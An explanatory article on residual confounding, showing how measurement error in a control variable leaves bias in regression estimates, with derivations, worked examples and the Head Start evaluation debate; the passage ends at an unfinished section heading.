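# Why controlling for a mismeasured variable removes only part of its confounding, and what this means for AI evaluation

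## Constructs, proxies and measurement error

Residual confounding is the part of a third variable's influence that remains in an association after an analyst tries to adjust for that variable. It often comes from measurement error, when the recorded value used for adjustment only loosely tracks the quantity it is meant to measure. Brunner and Austin (2009), in *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression*, trace warnings about this problem back to Stouffer in 1936 and to the statistician R. A. Fisher in 1938.

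Socioeconomic status is a common example of a construct, a quantity of interest that nobody can observe directly. A survey may instead ask families to tick a household income bracket, which researchers then use as a proxy, an observed variable that takes the place of the construct. Researchers rarely care about the bracket itself. As Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) point out in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, someone who studies school vouchers wants to know whether vouchers improve results after accounting for income in general, or for socioeconomic status, and not just for one survey item. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) lists income, wealth, education and occupation among the things from which researchers infer socioeconomic status. Income itself is hard to measure, since the wages that reach an account in a given month depend on when the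 month starts and when the employer pays. Depression, reasoning ability and the capabilities behind AI benchmark scores are also constructs.

### Confounding and adjustment

A confounder is a variable that influences both the predictor and the outcome, creating an association between them that the predictor does not cause. In a textbook example used by Westfall and Yarkoni, more people die in swimming pools on summer days when shops sell more ice cream, because people swim more and buy more ice cream in hot weather. In their simulated data for 120 days, ice cream sales and pool deaths correlate at 0.49.

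Adjusting for a variable, or "controlling for" it, means comparing cases that are alike in that variable. In a regression the analyst fits

Y = a + bX + cZ

where Y is pool deaths, X is ice cream sales and Z is temperature. The slope b then describes how deaths differ between days with different sales but the same temperature. If heat explains the whole association, b should come out near zero.

Partial correlation expresses the same idea on the scale of a correlation. It is the correlation between X and Y once the analyst has removed from each the part that Z predicts:

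r(XY·Z) = [r(XY) − r(XZ) × r(YZ)] / √[(1 − r(XZ)²)(1 − r(YZ)²)]

Suppose temperature correlates at 0.7 with sales and at 0.7 with deaths. The product is 0.49, which equals the raw correlation between sales and deaths, so the numerator of the partial correlation is zero. When Westfall and Yarkoni controlled for recorded temperature in their data, they found a partial correlation of −0.02, which is zero apart from sampling noise. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* that the square of a partial correlation is the share of the outcome's remaining variance, after accounting for the control variables, that the predictor explains.

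A significance test then uses the estimate to decide whether to report an association. The false-positive rate, or Type I error rate, is the probability that the test reports an association when none exists. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, a sound test has a false-positive rate of 5%. If a hundred teams each tested for a direct link between ice cream and drowning, and controlled for temperature using an accurate thermometer, about five would report a link even though none exists. Brunner and Austin write that p < 0.05 means that "it is socially acceptable to speak", and they care about the false-positive rate because many sciences use significance to filter what enters the literature.

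### The true-score model

The standard model of a noisy score comes from classical test theory, the branch of psychology that deals with the precision of tests. It treats the observed score W as the true value Z plus an error e:

W = Z + e

The error averages zero and is independent of Z. A person's true score, in this theory, is the average that the person would get over an endless series of independent administrations of the test. Because the two parts are independent, their variances add up to the variance of W. Reliability is the share of that variance that comes from Z:

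λ = var(Z) / var(W)

A perfect measure has λ = 1, a random number generator has λ = 0, and real proxies lie somewhere between. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* (Yu, Zoh and colleagues, 2024) observes that nobody would expect controlling for a random number generator's output to remove any bias.

Under this model, λ is also the squared correlation between the observed score and the true one. The covariance of W with Z is var(Z), so the squared correlation is var(Z)² divided by var(Z) × var(W), which reduces to λ. A researcher can estimate λ without observing Z by giving the same people the test twice. If the errors on the two occasions are independent, the two sets of scores share only Z, and their correlation equals λ.

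Questionnaires reach a decent reliability by asking about the same thing several times. Call items parallel if each one reflects the same Z with the same amount of independent error. Averaging k parallel items leaves Z as it was and divides the error variance by k, which gives the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of the whole scale:

λₖ = kλ / [1 + (k − 1)λ]

If an item has a reliability of 0.4 and a variance of 1, then 0.4 of that variance comes from Z and 0.6 from error. The average of six such items still has 0.4 from Z, but its error variance is 0.6/6 = 0.1, so the reliability of the scale is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Westfall and Yarkoni reason in reverse that, because psychologists conventionally accept a scale at about 0.8 and six items is a typical length, a typical single item has a reliability of about 0.4. A study that controls for a construct with one survey question may well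 have a measure of about that reliability, though a factual question can be more reliable than an item about feelings. The reliability is often unknown, because econometric studies that control for socioeconomic status hardly ever estimate or report it for the item they use. Each added item also raises reliability by less than the one before. Twelve parallel items would give 0.89, and it would take twenty-nine to reach 0.95.

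### Repeatability and correlation with the construct

Averaging removes errors that vary from one item or occasion to the next, but not errors that are the same each time. Zoh and colleagues compare relying on reproducible but inaccurate data to using a mismarked measuring tape, which gives the same wrong length on every attempt.

For adjustment the comparison needs a qualification. A tape that reads 5% long for everybody still correlates perfectly with true length, and it would work perfectly well as a control variable. A constant error is harmless in the same way: if all respondents exaggerate their exercise by the same number of minutes, the exaggeration drops out of the slopes, as Brunner and Austin's derivation confirms. The damage comes from stable errors that differ between people. Write

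W = Z + s + e

where s is a distortion that stays with a person at every repetition and e is fresh noise. Suppose Z contributes 0.5 of the variance, s contributes 0.4 and e contributes 0.1, all independently. Two administrations of the test then correlate at 0.9, which looks excellent. The squared correlation with the construct is 0.5.

Self-reported diet is a severe example of this problem. Zoh and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of five large validation studies that checked questionnaires against biological markers of intake. Self-reports explained less than 10% of the variance in true energy intake, yet some investigators defend them because they are reproducible. Socioeconomic status is similarly hard to measure. A family can report the same income bracket every year, but that answer still leaves out its savings and education. Yu and colleagues point out that a researcher's belief that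 a person's highest degree measures socioeconomic status does not make it valid enough to eliminate socioeconomic status as a source of bias.

How well a proxy adjusts for a construct depends on the squared correlation between the two, because only the part of the proxy that varies with the construct can stand in for it in a regression. From here on, λ denotes this squared correlation. The correlation between repeated administrations of the proxy is at best an upper bound on λ.

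### Classical, Berkson and differential error

Classical error, the kind of error in the true-score model, is random and independent of the true value and of every other variable in the analysis. *Berkson measurement error in epidemiology* (Freedman, 2018) gives the example of a short-term blood pressure reading, which varies around the person's true average because of the instrument, biological variation and fluctuations over time. Readings with classical error are more spread out than the true values.

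Berkson error works in the opposite direction. It bears the name of Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician who described it in 1950, and its model is

Z = W + e

with an error that is independent of the recorded value W. It arises when the record holds an assigned value and the truth scatters around it. Berkson's own case was a volume that an experimenter pipettes into a test tube. In studies of workplaces, researchers often give every worker in a group the group's average exposure. The recorded values are then less spread out than the true ones. In a linear regression, Berkson error in a lone predictor leaves the slope unbiased and costs only precision, though Cooper, Powers and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*, add that it may bias the estimate in log-linear models.

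That result has made Berkson error seem safer than it is. Freedman says the adage that it causes no bias is wrong, and he shows what happens when the error is in the outcome. An analysis that used predicted potassium intake put the gap in intake between 50-year-old women with postgraduate and with high-school education at 66 mg per 1,000 kcal, while the unbiased estimate was 220. Berkson error in a control variable can also cause bias. If an analyst controls for the average income of a neighbourhood, the differences in income within the neighbourhood remain, and they can still influence both the predictor and the outcome.

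Differential error depends on the predictor or the outcome even when the true value is fixed. For example, patients may recall their past exposures differently from the healthy people they are compared with. Differential error can occur even when the measurement is taken before the outcome. Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, give the example of people with a strong family history of disease, who may recall that history more accurately and are also at higher risk. They add that cutting a continuous variable into categories can turn non-differential error into differential error, so grouping income into brackets may introduce this problem. Yu and colleagues write that "all bets are off" once errors are tied to other important factors in the model. The bias can go either way, and an analyst cannot tell which without a full account of how the errors arise.

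### Error in a single predictor

Suppose the truth is Y = βZ + u, where u is unrelated noise, and the analyst has only W, a version of Z with classical error. The slope from regressing Y on W is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of W. The error is independent of Y, so it adds nothing to the covariance, but it does inflate the variance:

cov(W, Y) / var(W) = β × var(Z) / var(W) = λβ

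With a reliability λ of 0.4, a true slope of 1 appears as 0.4. On a scatter plot, the noise spreads the points horizontally without changing their heights, so the fitted line is flatter. Statisticians call this attenuation. Charles Spearman showed more than a century ago that the corresponding correlation is multiplied by the square root of λ. Classical error in Y, by contrast, adds scatter around the line but leaves the slope unbiased.

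Attenuation is a fairly benign fault. If β is zero, λβ is also zero, so noise in a lone predictor cannot create an association where none exists. The false-positive rate stays at 5%, but, as *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* explains, the noise reduces the power to detect real effects. A larger sample can make up for that, though van Smeden and colleagues warn that a study with low reliability may need fifty or more times as many observations. A researcher who finds an association despite the noise might reasonably guess that the true one is stronger, but this holds only on average. When researchers select the statistically significant results from imprecise data, the selected effects tend to be exaggerated.

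Brunner and Austin think that the familiar one-predictor case gives analysts "a false sense of security". As an example, Yu and colleagues cite the economists Gibson and Zezza, who wrote that classical errors in a predictor give "a conservative lower bound" on its effect. This reasoning fails once the regression contains a second predictor. Suppose W is now a control that measures the confounder Z with noise, and X is the predictor of interest. The noise weakens the slope of W much as before. But because X is correlated with Z, the slope of X absorbs some of the influence of Z that W fails to capture, and it can differ from zero even if X has no effect. The direction in which the estimate moves depends on how the variables are related. According to *Random measurement error*, with one predictor and one confounder, random error can weaken the association, strengthen it or leave it unchanged.

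Westfall and Yarkoni's ice cream data show how much confounding measurement error can leave behind. They replaced the recorded temperature with people's ratings of how hot the day felt, and set the reliability of the ratings to 0.4. The partial correlation between ice cream sales and pool deaths rose from −0.02 to 0.33 and was highly significant. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, the spurious link appeared 92% of the time, compared with the test's nominal false positive rate of 5%.

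The same mistake affected early analyses of Head Start, the American preschool programme for poor children. Children who attended a short summer version did worse on an educational test than children who had not attended, even after the analysts controlled for socioeconomic status, and some readers concluded that the programme did harm. Campbell and Erlbacher objected in 1970 that socioeconomic status was measured with error, so controlling for it could not fully correct for the differences between the two groups. According to Brunner and Austin, later re-analyses that allowed for the error ruled out harm. The remaining dispute was over whether the data showed any benefit for White children in the summer version.

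## How much confounding a noisy control leaves behind

Controlling for a noisy measure of a confounder produces an estimate between the one with no control and the one that a perfect measure would give. In the simplest case, with one predictor and one confounder, a short formula locates the estimate between these two using only the reliability of the control and the correlation between the confounder and the predictor.

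### The residual-bias formula

Let the confounder Z and the predictor X both have a variance of 1, and let δ be the correlation between them. The outcome depends only on Z:

Y = γZ + u

Here γ is the effect of Z, and u is noise unrelated to the other variables. X has no effect on Y, so any slope a regression gives X is bias.

Without a control, the slope of Y on X is cov(X, Y)/var(X). X covaries with Y only through Z, so the covariance is γδ. Because var(X) is 1, the slope is also γδ. In the ice cream example, this slope is the raw link between sales and pool deaths, which comes entirely from temperature.

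The analyst now adds a control. Z itself is unavailable, so the control is W = Z + e, with classical error e and reliability λ. Because λ is var(Z)/var(W) and var(Z) is 1, the variance of W is 1/λ. In a regression of Y on X and W, the slope of X is

b = [var(W) × cov(X, Y) − cov(X, W) × cov(W, Y)] / [var(X) × var(W) − cov(X, W)²]

The error is independent of X and Y, so it leaves the covariances as they would be for Z: cov(X, W) is δ and cov(W, Y) is γ. It raises only the variance of W. Putting in these values gives

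b = (γδ/λ − γδ) / (1/λ − δ²)

and multiplying top and bottom by λ gives

b = γδ(1 − λ) / (1 − λδ²)

The bias before adjustment was γδ, so the share of it that survives is

(1 − λ) / (1 − λδ²)

Adjustment removes all of the confounding when the control is perfect (λ = 1) and none of it when the control is pure noise (λ = 0). The confounder's effect γ cancels out of the share of bias that remains, so adjustment removes the same fraction of the bias from a strong confounder as from a weak one, although the strong one causes more bias to begin with.

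The sample size does not appear in the formula. Brunner and Austin prove that the estimate converges to a nonzero value as the sample grows, whatever the distribution of the variables. More data make the estimate more precise without moving it towards zero, so the chance of a false finding goes up.

X gets a nonzero slope because it helps predict Z. Y is γZ plus unrelated noise, so regressing Y on X and W gives γ times the slopes from regressing Z on X and W. X would add nothing to the prediction of Z if W measured Z exactly, but it does add information when W is noisy.

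Suppose people gave two summer days the same heat rating, but shops sold far more ice cream on one of them. A rating with a reliability of 0.4 separates hot days from mild ones poorly, so the day with higher sales was probably hotter, and hotter days bring more pool deaths. If temperature again correlates at 0.7 with both sales and deaths, then of two days with the same rating, the one with sales one standard deviation higher is on average 0.52 standard deviations hotter. Multiplying by 0.7 gives a slope of 0.37 for deaths on sales after controlling for the rating, compared with 0.49 without the control.

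With these values the slope equals the partial correlation. The result, 0.37, is close to the 0.33 that Westfall and Yarkoni found in their simulated data, and the difference is well within the sampling noise for 120 days.

### Why a stronger link between predictor and confounder makes it worse

A control with a reliability of 0.8 removes about 80% of the bias only when δ is close to zero, where there is hardly any bias to remove. At every other value of δ, it removes less. The table shows the share of the original bias that remains.

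| Correlation between X and Z (δ) | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 11% | 22% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 13% | 25% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 9% | 18% | 33% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 22% | 37% | 57% | 89% |

When the predictor and the confounder correlate at δ = 0.7, controlling for a questionnaire scale with the conventionally acceptable reliability of 0.8 leaves a third of the bias in place. Controlling for a single item with a reliability of 0.4 leaves three quarters. If the correlation is 0.9, even controlling for the scale leaves more than half.

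The remaining bias grows faster than these percentages, because a stronger link between X and Z also increases the initial confounding. When γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.8, raising δ from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the unadjusted bias from 0.35 to 0.45, but more than doubles the bias after adjustment, from 0.12 to 0.26.

A blog post on statistical practice, *Adding a Variable Measured with Error to a Regression*, puts the result in a form that makes the reason easier to see. The coefficient with the noisy control is a weighted average of the coefficient with a perfect control and the coefficient with no control. The weight on the perfect control is signal/(signal + noise). The signal is the part of Z's variance that the other predictors in the regression do not already explain, and the noise is the variance of the measurement error. In the notation used here,

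weight = (1 − δ²) / [(1 − δ²) + (1 − λ)/λ]

and subtracting this weight from 1 gives back the surviving share.

For a control with a reliability of 0.8, the noise is 0.25. If δ is 0.7, X explains 49% of Z's variance, which leaves a signal of 0.51 and a weight of 0.51/0.76, or 67%. If δ is 0.9, X explains 81% and the signal falls to 0.19. The noise is still 0.25, so the weight drops to 43%.

When we estimate the effect of X, how much confounding we remove by adjusting for W depends on how well W measures Z among people with the same X. If X and Z are closely related, these people hardly differ in Z, but their measurement errors vary as much as anyone's, so most of the variation in W among them is error. A test that distinguishes well between people in a whole population may therefore distinguish poorly between people with the same X.

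This is a problem because researchers usually choose a control for its close connection with the predictor. *Controlling for confounding variables in correlational research* (Vanhove, 2015) gives an example from language learning. People with more musical ability may learn a second language better, but both skills may draw on phonological short-term memory, the ability to hold speech sounds in mind for a few seconds. A researcher can control for a digit-span test, in which people repeat strings of numbers, but this is a rough measure of that memory. As the link between musical ability and phonological memory gets stronger, controlling for memory becomes more important, but a rough test removes a smaller share of the confounding. Vanhove advises reading "we controlled for the confound" as "we controlled for a measure of the confound", which usually corrects too little.

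Better measurement removes more of the bias, but the number of items needed rises steeply. Removing nine tenths of the bias at δ = 0.7 requires a reliability of about 0.95. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a scale made of parallel items with a reliability of 0.4 each would need 27 of them. At δ = 0.9, the same target requires a reliability of about 0.98 and 72 items, and few surveys can fit that many questions on one background variable.

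*Adding a Variable Measured with Error to a Regression* points out that the noise also includes any gap between the recorded variable and the construct that should be controlled for. The weighted average holds exactly only if that gap is unrelated to the predictor and the outcome.

The post grew out of a comment on a study of highly processed food and death. The author had argued that if a coefficient falls substantially when an analyst adds a noisy control, it would fall much further with an accurate one. The formula supports this under classical error. In the ice cream example, confounding explains the association completely, but adding a control with a reliability of 0.4 only lowers the coefficient from 0.49 to 0.37. Because three quarters of the coefficient remains, an analyst might think the association is fairly robust.

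### When the predictor is noisy as well

So far X has been exact. Suppose instead that the analyst records X with independent classical error, and let κ be its reliability. The same derivation, with var(X) replaced by 1/κ, gives

b = κγδ(1 − λ) / (1 − κλδ²)

Noise in the predictor attenuates the unadjusted slope to κγδ, where κ is the predictor's reliability. It also makes the surviving share somewhat smaller, at (1 − λ)/(1 − κλδ²). With δ = 0.7, γ = 0.7 and λ = 0.8, the false slope left after adjustment is 0.16 for an exact predictor, or 33% of its unadjusted slope. For a predictor with a reliability of 0.8, it is 0.11, or 29%.

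The false effect is therefore largest when the predictor is measured precisely and the control roughly, because noise in the control creates the effect and noise in the predictor shrinks it. A researcher can easily end up with this combination by measuring the variable of interest carefully but asking only one question about family background. Making the predictor less reliable would not solve the problem, because it would weaken real effects too.

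The distortion can be large even when both measures are poor. Westfall and Yarkoni consider a predictor whose true partial correlation with the outcome is only 0.01. The confounder correlates at 0.7 with both the predictor and the outcome, and both measures have a reliability of 0.4. In samples of 100 people, the average estimate is 0.22, and 95% of the estimates lie between 0.02 and 0.40, a range that excludes the true value. They use the example to answer researchers who prefer estimating effects to testing whether they are exactly zero. An estimate from the same regression has the same bias, and so do Bayesian methods unless the model includes the measurement error.

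Brunner and Austin give a more general version in which the measurement errors in X and Z can be correlated. For example, people who exaggerate how much they exercise may also under-report how many snacks they eat. If X and Z are positively correlated, errors that move in opposite directions add to the bias, while errors that move together reduce it and can reverse it if they are strong enough.

The residual bias also adds to any real effect that X has. If the true slope of an exact X is τ, the regression estimates

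τ + γδ(1 − λ) / (1 − λδ²)

When τ and the bias have opposite signs, the estimate can have the wrong sign. Brunner and Austin simulated such a case with 500 observations and a predictor whose true effect was negative. The confounder had an effect of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with the predictor, and its measure had a reliability of 0.5. With these values, the formula gives a bias of +0.76. In the simulation, the estimated slope was significantly negative when the true slope was well below −0.76, and it was rarely significant near that value. As the true slope rose from there towards zero, the estimate was increasingly likely to be significantly positive, which would lead a researcher to conclude the opposite of the truth.

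### Early statements of the problem

In the 1930s, Fisher and the sociologist Stouffer warned about partial correlations, Fisher in the seventh edition of *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*. In 1960, the psychometrician Frederic Lord addressed group comparisons with a method of covariance analysis for large samples and a fallible control variable. In 1965, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman published a paper on how the control of spurious associations depends on the reliability of the controlled variable.

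William Cochran's 1968 review of measurement error in statistics brought together the results for multiple regression. With two predictors, he showed that measurement error in one can bias the estimated slope of the other, no matter how large the sample. He assumed that all the variables were normally distributed, and Brunner and Austin later removed that assumption.

None of this had much effect on practice. Brunner and Austin write that a typical regression textbook may warn about measurement error, but its worked examples will apply ordinary regression to predictors that obviously contain it. Westfall and Yarkoni searched Google Scholar for "after controlling for" and "after adjusting for", and each phrase returned more than 300,000 results. Many of those studies will have had good measures or weak confounders, but a reader cannot tell which ones without knowing the reliability of the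 control.

### Two groups that start from different places

Evaluations of social programmes usually compare a group that took part with one that did not. The predictor is then group membership, which simplifies the formula.

Suppose the two groups' averages on the true covariate differ by Δ. In a preschool study, the covariate might be how well children were developing before the programme. Suppose also that the programme has no effect, and that within each group the outcome rises by β for every unit of the covariate, so β has the role that γ had above. The groups' average outcomes then differ by βΔ.

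Analysis of covariance, which is a regression with a variable for group membership, tries to remove this gap. It estimates the slope of the outcome on the recorded covariate within the groups, multiplies the slope by the groups' difference on the covariate, and subtracts the result. Random errors average out within each group, so the recorded difference is still Δ. The slope, however, is attenuated to λβ. The adjustment subtracts λβΔ when it should subtract βΔ, and leaves

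βΔ − λβΔ = (1 − λ)βΔ

Here λ has to be the reliability within a group. This is lower than the reliability across both groups, because pooling them adds the difference between the groups to the true variance. With this λ, 1 − λ equals the surviving share from the earlier formula.

For example, suppose that children who enter a programme average 90 points on a perfect test of school readiness and children in the comparison group average 100. Later scores rise one for one with readiness, and the evaluators have a readiness test with a reliability of 0.8. If the programme has no effect, the programme children will still appear to be 0.2 × 10 = 2 points behind after adjustment. A programme that raised scores by 2 points would appear to have no effect.

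Matching individual children does not avoid this. Suppose a child from each group has a recorded score of 95. With a reliability of 0.8, the score contains some measurement error, so the best estimate of each child's true level is closer to the average of that child's own group. The programme group averages 90, so the estimate for the programme child is 90 + 0.8 × 5 = 94. The comparison group averages 100, so the estimate for the comparison child is 100 − 0.8 × 5 = 96. Children matched in this way therefore still differ in true level by 2 points on average, the same gap as before. On a second test, their scores will tend to move towards their own group averages.

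### The 1969 evaluation of Head Start

Head Start began in 1965 as a pilot programme. Its first national evaluation was *The impact of Head Start* (1969), by Westinghouse Learning Corporation and Ohio University. Barnow's *Evaluating Project Head Start* (1973) describes the evaluation's design and reanalyses its data.

The researchers drew 300 Head Start centres at random and screened 225 of them to find 104 that could take part, 75 with summer programmes and 29 with full-year ones. Critics argued that the centres that dropped out were the most effective, though Barnow writes that these critics had no strong evidence. At each centre the researchers sampled eight former participants from each of the first three school grades. They looked in the same neighbourhoods for eight children per grade who had been eligible for Head Start but had not attended. They matched the two groups on age, sex,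 kindergarten attendance and ethnic background.

The researchers interviewed the parents about their socioeconomic status and used the answers as a covariate, rather than matching children on it. They used the Hollingshead index, which rates the occupation and education of the head of the household on seven-point scales, then adds seven times the occupation score to four times the education score. It leaves out income, family size and the other parent's education. Since nobody had tested the children before the programme, the index also had to stand in for any difference in their early development.

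The children took the Illinois Test of Psycholinguistic Abilities and an achievement test for their grade. The researchers averaged the results for each group in each neighbourhood and ran an analysis of covariance. Most of their analyses found a zero or negative effect for summer programmes and a small positive effect for full-year programmes. The researchers recommended phasing out summer programmes as soon as possible in favour of full-year ones. Magidson and Sorbom (1980) write in *Adjusting for Confounding Factors in Quasi-Experiments* that the negative findings were used to justify phasing out the summer programmes.

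The psychologists Donald Campbell and Albert Erlebacher published their objection the following year. They argued that compensatory programmes go to the neediest children, and that evaluators then draw a comparison group from untreated children in the same community, who are often more able on average. Under those conditions, matching, analysis of covariance and partial correlation all tend to make the programme look harmful. In the two-group formula, Δ is negative for the programme children and the covariate's reliability is well below 1, so a negative gap remains after adjustment even if the programme does nothing.

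The data fit the first part of this argument. Among first-graders from two-parent families, the children who had attended summer Head Start came from households with an average income of $5,049, compared with $5,859 in the comparison group, and they had more siblings. Barnow used the comparison group to estimate how background predicted the ability score, then predicted scores for both groups from background alone. He calculated that without the programme, the Head Start children would have scored 0.76 points lower than the others, equivalent to about 3.8 IQ points.

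If the background variables are noisy, the 0.76 figure estimates λβΔ, the part of the gap that adjustment removes. At an assumed reliability of 0.7, the full gap would be roughly 1.09 points, and 0.33 would remain as bias after adjustment. Barnow's adjusted estimate for White children in this sample was −0.36 points, which did not differ significantly from zero. An ordinary amount of measurement error could therefore produce nearly all of the apparent harm. The comparison is only approximate, because the 0.76 covers children of all ethnic groups.

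The kindergarten results from the same data suggest a bias in the other direction. In all ten samples Barnow analysed, children who had attended kindergarten came from more advantaged homes than children who had not. After adjustment, White children who had attended kindergarten scored higher in every sample. Barnow thought these estimates were probably inflated and declined to recommend expanding kindergarten based on them.

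However, Campbell and Erlebacher's argument depends on how children were selected for the programme. Goldberger, in *Selection Bias in Evaluating Treatment Effects*, took up their critique and worked out the consequences of non-random assignment. He and Barnow both showed that one kind of selection causes no bias. Suppose administrators rank the eligible children on a recorded socioeconomic score and enrol the lower half. An analyst who controls for that score gets an unbiased estimate of the programme's effect, even though the score is noisy and the groups differ. Group membership depends only on the recorded score, so once the analyst knows the score, membership adds no information about the child's true level. The bias arises when selection depends on the child's true need, or on something else that the recorded score captures badly.

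Head Start centres operated independently, and the evaluation began only after the children had attended. Barnow concluded that without knowing how children were selected, nobody could tell whether estimates from the Westinghouse data were biased, or even be sure in which direction. Campbell and Erlebacher's account is more plausible, because a programme that seeks out the poorest families probably selects on more than the answers to two questions about the head of the household, but this is an inference about how the centres recruited.

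In his own reanalysis, Barnow tried to capture more of the children's background instead of modelling the error. He replaced the index with separate variables for each parent's education and occupation, and added income and family size. He also analysed individual children rather than neighbourhood averages, and allowed the effect to differ between groups. In three of his four first-grade samples, the estimates for Black children were positive, equivalent to four to ten IQ points. The estimates were also positive for White first-graders living only with their mothers, but stayed slightly negative for White children with both parents at home. He found no evidence that the gains lasted.

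Later analysts modelled the measurement error. Jay Magidson (1977), in *Toward a Causal Model Approach for Adjusting for Preexisting Differences*, treated the socioeconomic variables as imperfect measures of the factors behind them. His approach gave small positive estimates on part of the Westinghouse data, whereas the original analysis had found the programme ineffective. Bentler and Woodward (1978), in *A Head Start Reevaluation*, fitted their own models to the same data as Magidson, and none of their tests could reject the hypothesis that the programme had no effect on cognitive abilities.

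The two reanalyses disagree less than they seem to, because a small positive estimate can easily be compatible with zero, and failing to reject zero does not show that a programme has no effect. Barnow had already quoted a warning from the economists Cain and Watts that data may fail to rule out zero and be equally consistent with a very large effect. For the same reason, Bentler and Woodward's tests cannot by themselves exclude a small harm, so Brunner and Austin's statement that the reanalyses "entirely" ruled out harm needs more support than those tests provide. However, the original evidence for harm had depended on treating the Hollingshead index as a perfect measure of the children's circumstances.

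Magidson returned to the data with Dag Sörbom in 1980. They modeled the Head Start and comparison children as separate populations and formally tested whether the two were equal on an unobserved factor they called socio-economic advantage. They report that their model fitted the data better than any earlier model, and that the results did not support the original evaluators' strong conclusions.

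## When adjusting for a noisy proxy helps and when it misleads

The residual-bias formula assumes a linear regression, a single confounder and classical error. Under these assumptions, the estimate with a noisy control lies between the estimate with no control and the one with a perfect control. Partial control is therefore better than none, and the remaining bias has the same direction as the bias without control. When the assumptions don't hold, adjustment can make an estimate worse.

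Westfall and Yarkoni's finding that false positives are most common at moderate reliability, and rare when reliability is near 0 or 1, is not a reason to leave out moderately reliable controls. Zoh and colleagues traced the pattern to a calculation that gave the predictor and the control the same reliability. A poor control therefore always came with a poor predictor, and a predictor that is nearly all noise cannot show an association with anything. If the predictor's reliability stays at 0.8 in the ice cream example, raising the control's reliability from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the false slope from 0.37 to 0.24 to 0.06.

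### Conditions for a reduction in bias

In 1980 the epidemiologist Sander Greenland argued that adjusting for a binary proxy of a binary confounder gives an estimate between the unadjusted estimate and the true effect, provided the proxy's error is non-differential. Ogburn and VanderWeele showed in 2012 that non-differential error is not enough, but that the claim holds if the confounder also moves the outcome in the same direction among treated and untreated people. They thought this second condition was likely to hold in most epidemiological applications.

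This condition can fail when a drug helps only severely ill patients. Suppose half of patients have severe disease and half have mild disease, and doctors give the drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Mild patients do not change with or without the drug. Severe patients gain 12 points on a health scale with it and lose 12 without it, so the average effect over all patients is 12 points. Treated patients gain 9.6 points on average and untreated patients lose 2.4, so the unadjusted difference is also 12 points.

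The analyst then adjusts for a blood test that flags half of the severe patients and none of the mild ones. To do this, the analyst compares treated and untreated patients within each test result and averages the differences, weighted by the number of patients. The difference is 24 points among the quarter of patients who are flagged and 9.3 among the rest, for an average of 13. Before adjustment, both group averages were 3.6 points too high, so the errors cancelled. Adjustment reduces the errors to 3 points for the treated and 2 for the untreated, so both averages become more accurate but the difference between them becomes less accurate.

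An analyst can check for this problem. In *On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder*, Peña (2020) proved that if the average outcome rises with the proxy in both treatment groups, or falls in both, the same is true of the confounder. In the example, flagged patients do better than unflagged patients in the treated group but worse in the untreated group, so the guarantee does not apply. Adjustment can still help when the two directions differ, and a follow-up paper, *On the Non-Monotonicity of a Non-Differentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder* (2021), identifies conditions under which it does.

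With more than two categories, the kind of recording error also matters. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (2016) says that some form of monotonicity seems indispensable here. Ogburn and VanderWeele's 2013 result for ordered categories also requires misclassification to be "tapered", meaning that the right category is at least as likely to be recorded as any single wrong one, and that wrong categories don't become more likely the further they are from the right one.

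Suppose a survey codes family income as 1, 2 or 3, but half of the forms print the scale in reverse. Middle-income families still get a 2, while low and high incomes become indistinguishable. The low-, middle- and high-income groups are equal in size, and their average test scores are 50, 70 and 70. Tutoring has no effect, and 20% of low-income, 20% of middle-income and 80% of high-income children receive it. Without adjustment, tutored children score 5.6 points higher. After adjustment for the income code, the false advantage grows to 8 points. Before adjustment, the middle group partly masked the confounding because it contributed many untutored children with high scores. Adjustment removes this masking by comparing middle-income children only with each other.

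Zhang and Lee (2024), in *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder*, give a condition that also covers continuous confounders. It applies to a binary treatment and non-differential error, and it has two parts:

- As the confounder rises, the chance of treatment must move in one direction only, and so must the average outcome in each treatment group.
- A higher recorded value must point to a higher true value, both overall and within each treatment group.

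The proof has two steps, which are easiest to follow when higher values of the confounder raise both the chance of treatment and the outcome. First, among people with the same recorded value, those with higher true values are more likely to have been treated and also have higher outcomes, so even after adjustment the treated average is too high and the untreated average too low. Second, without adjustment, the treated also cluster at high recorded values, which raises their average further. The adjusted estimate therefore lies between the unadjusted estimate and the true effect.

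The second part of the condition holds for many ordinary kinds of error. Zhang and Lee show that it covers independent normal noise, the noise that the US Census Bureau added to its 2020 data for privacy, and the error introduced when a survey records a continuous variable, such as age or income, in ranges. It does not cover variables whose categories have no natural order.

The first part is easier to violate. Yu and colleagues note that mortality is often lowest at intermediate values of body mass index and higher at low and high values. Suppose three equally large groups with low, middle and high index values have death rates of 12%, 6% and 12%, and that 25%, 50% and 75% of their members have a habit that has no effect on mortality. People with and without the habit both die at a rate of 10%, so the unadjusted comparison is correct. An analyst who adjusts only for whether the index is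 high combines the low and middle groups, and finds that people there with the habit die at a rate of 8% and people without it at 9.6%. Averaged over all three groups, the habit seems to lower the death rate by about one percentage point.

Even when grouping reduces bias, it may not reduce it by much. Splitting a perfectly measured, normally distributed confounder at its median produces a proxy whose squared correlation with the original is 0.64. If the predictor correlates at 0.7 with the confounder, 53% of the bias remains. When Brunner and Austin took the much milder step of replacing a confounder's values with their ranks, the usual test still found a nonexistent effect in 544 of 1,000 simulated data sets. Splitting a noisy control into "high" and "low" also makes it less reliable, according to work by MacCallum that Yu and colleagues cite. Some researchers defend such splits because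 they believe rough categories are more reliable, which Yu and colleagues list among the misperceptions they meet in research.

### When people act on the recorded value

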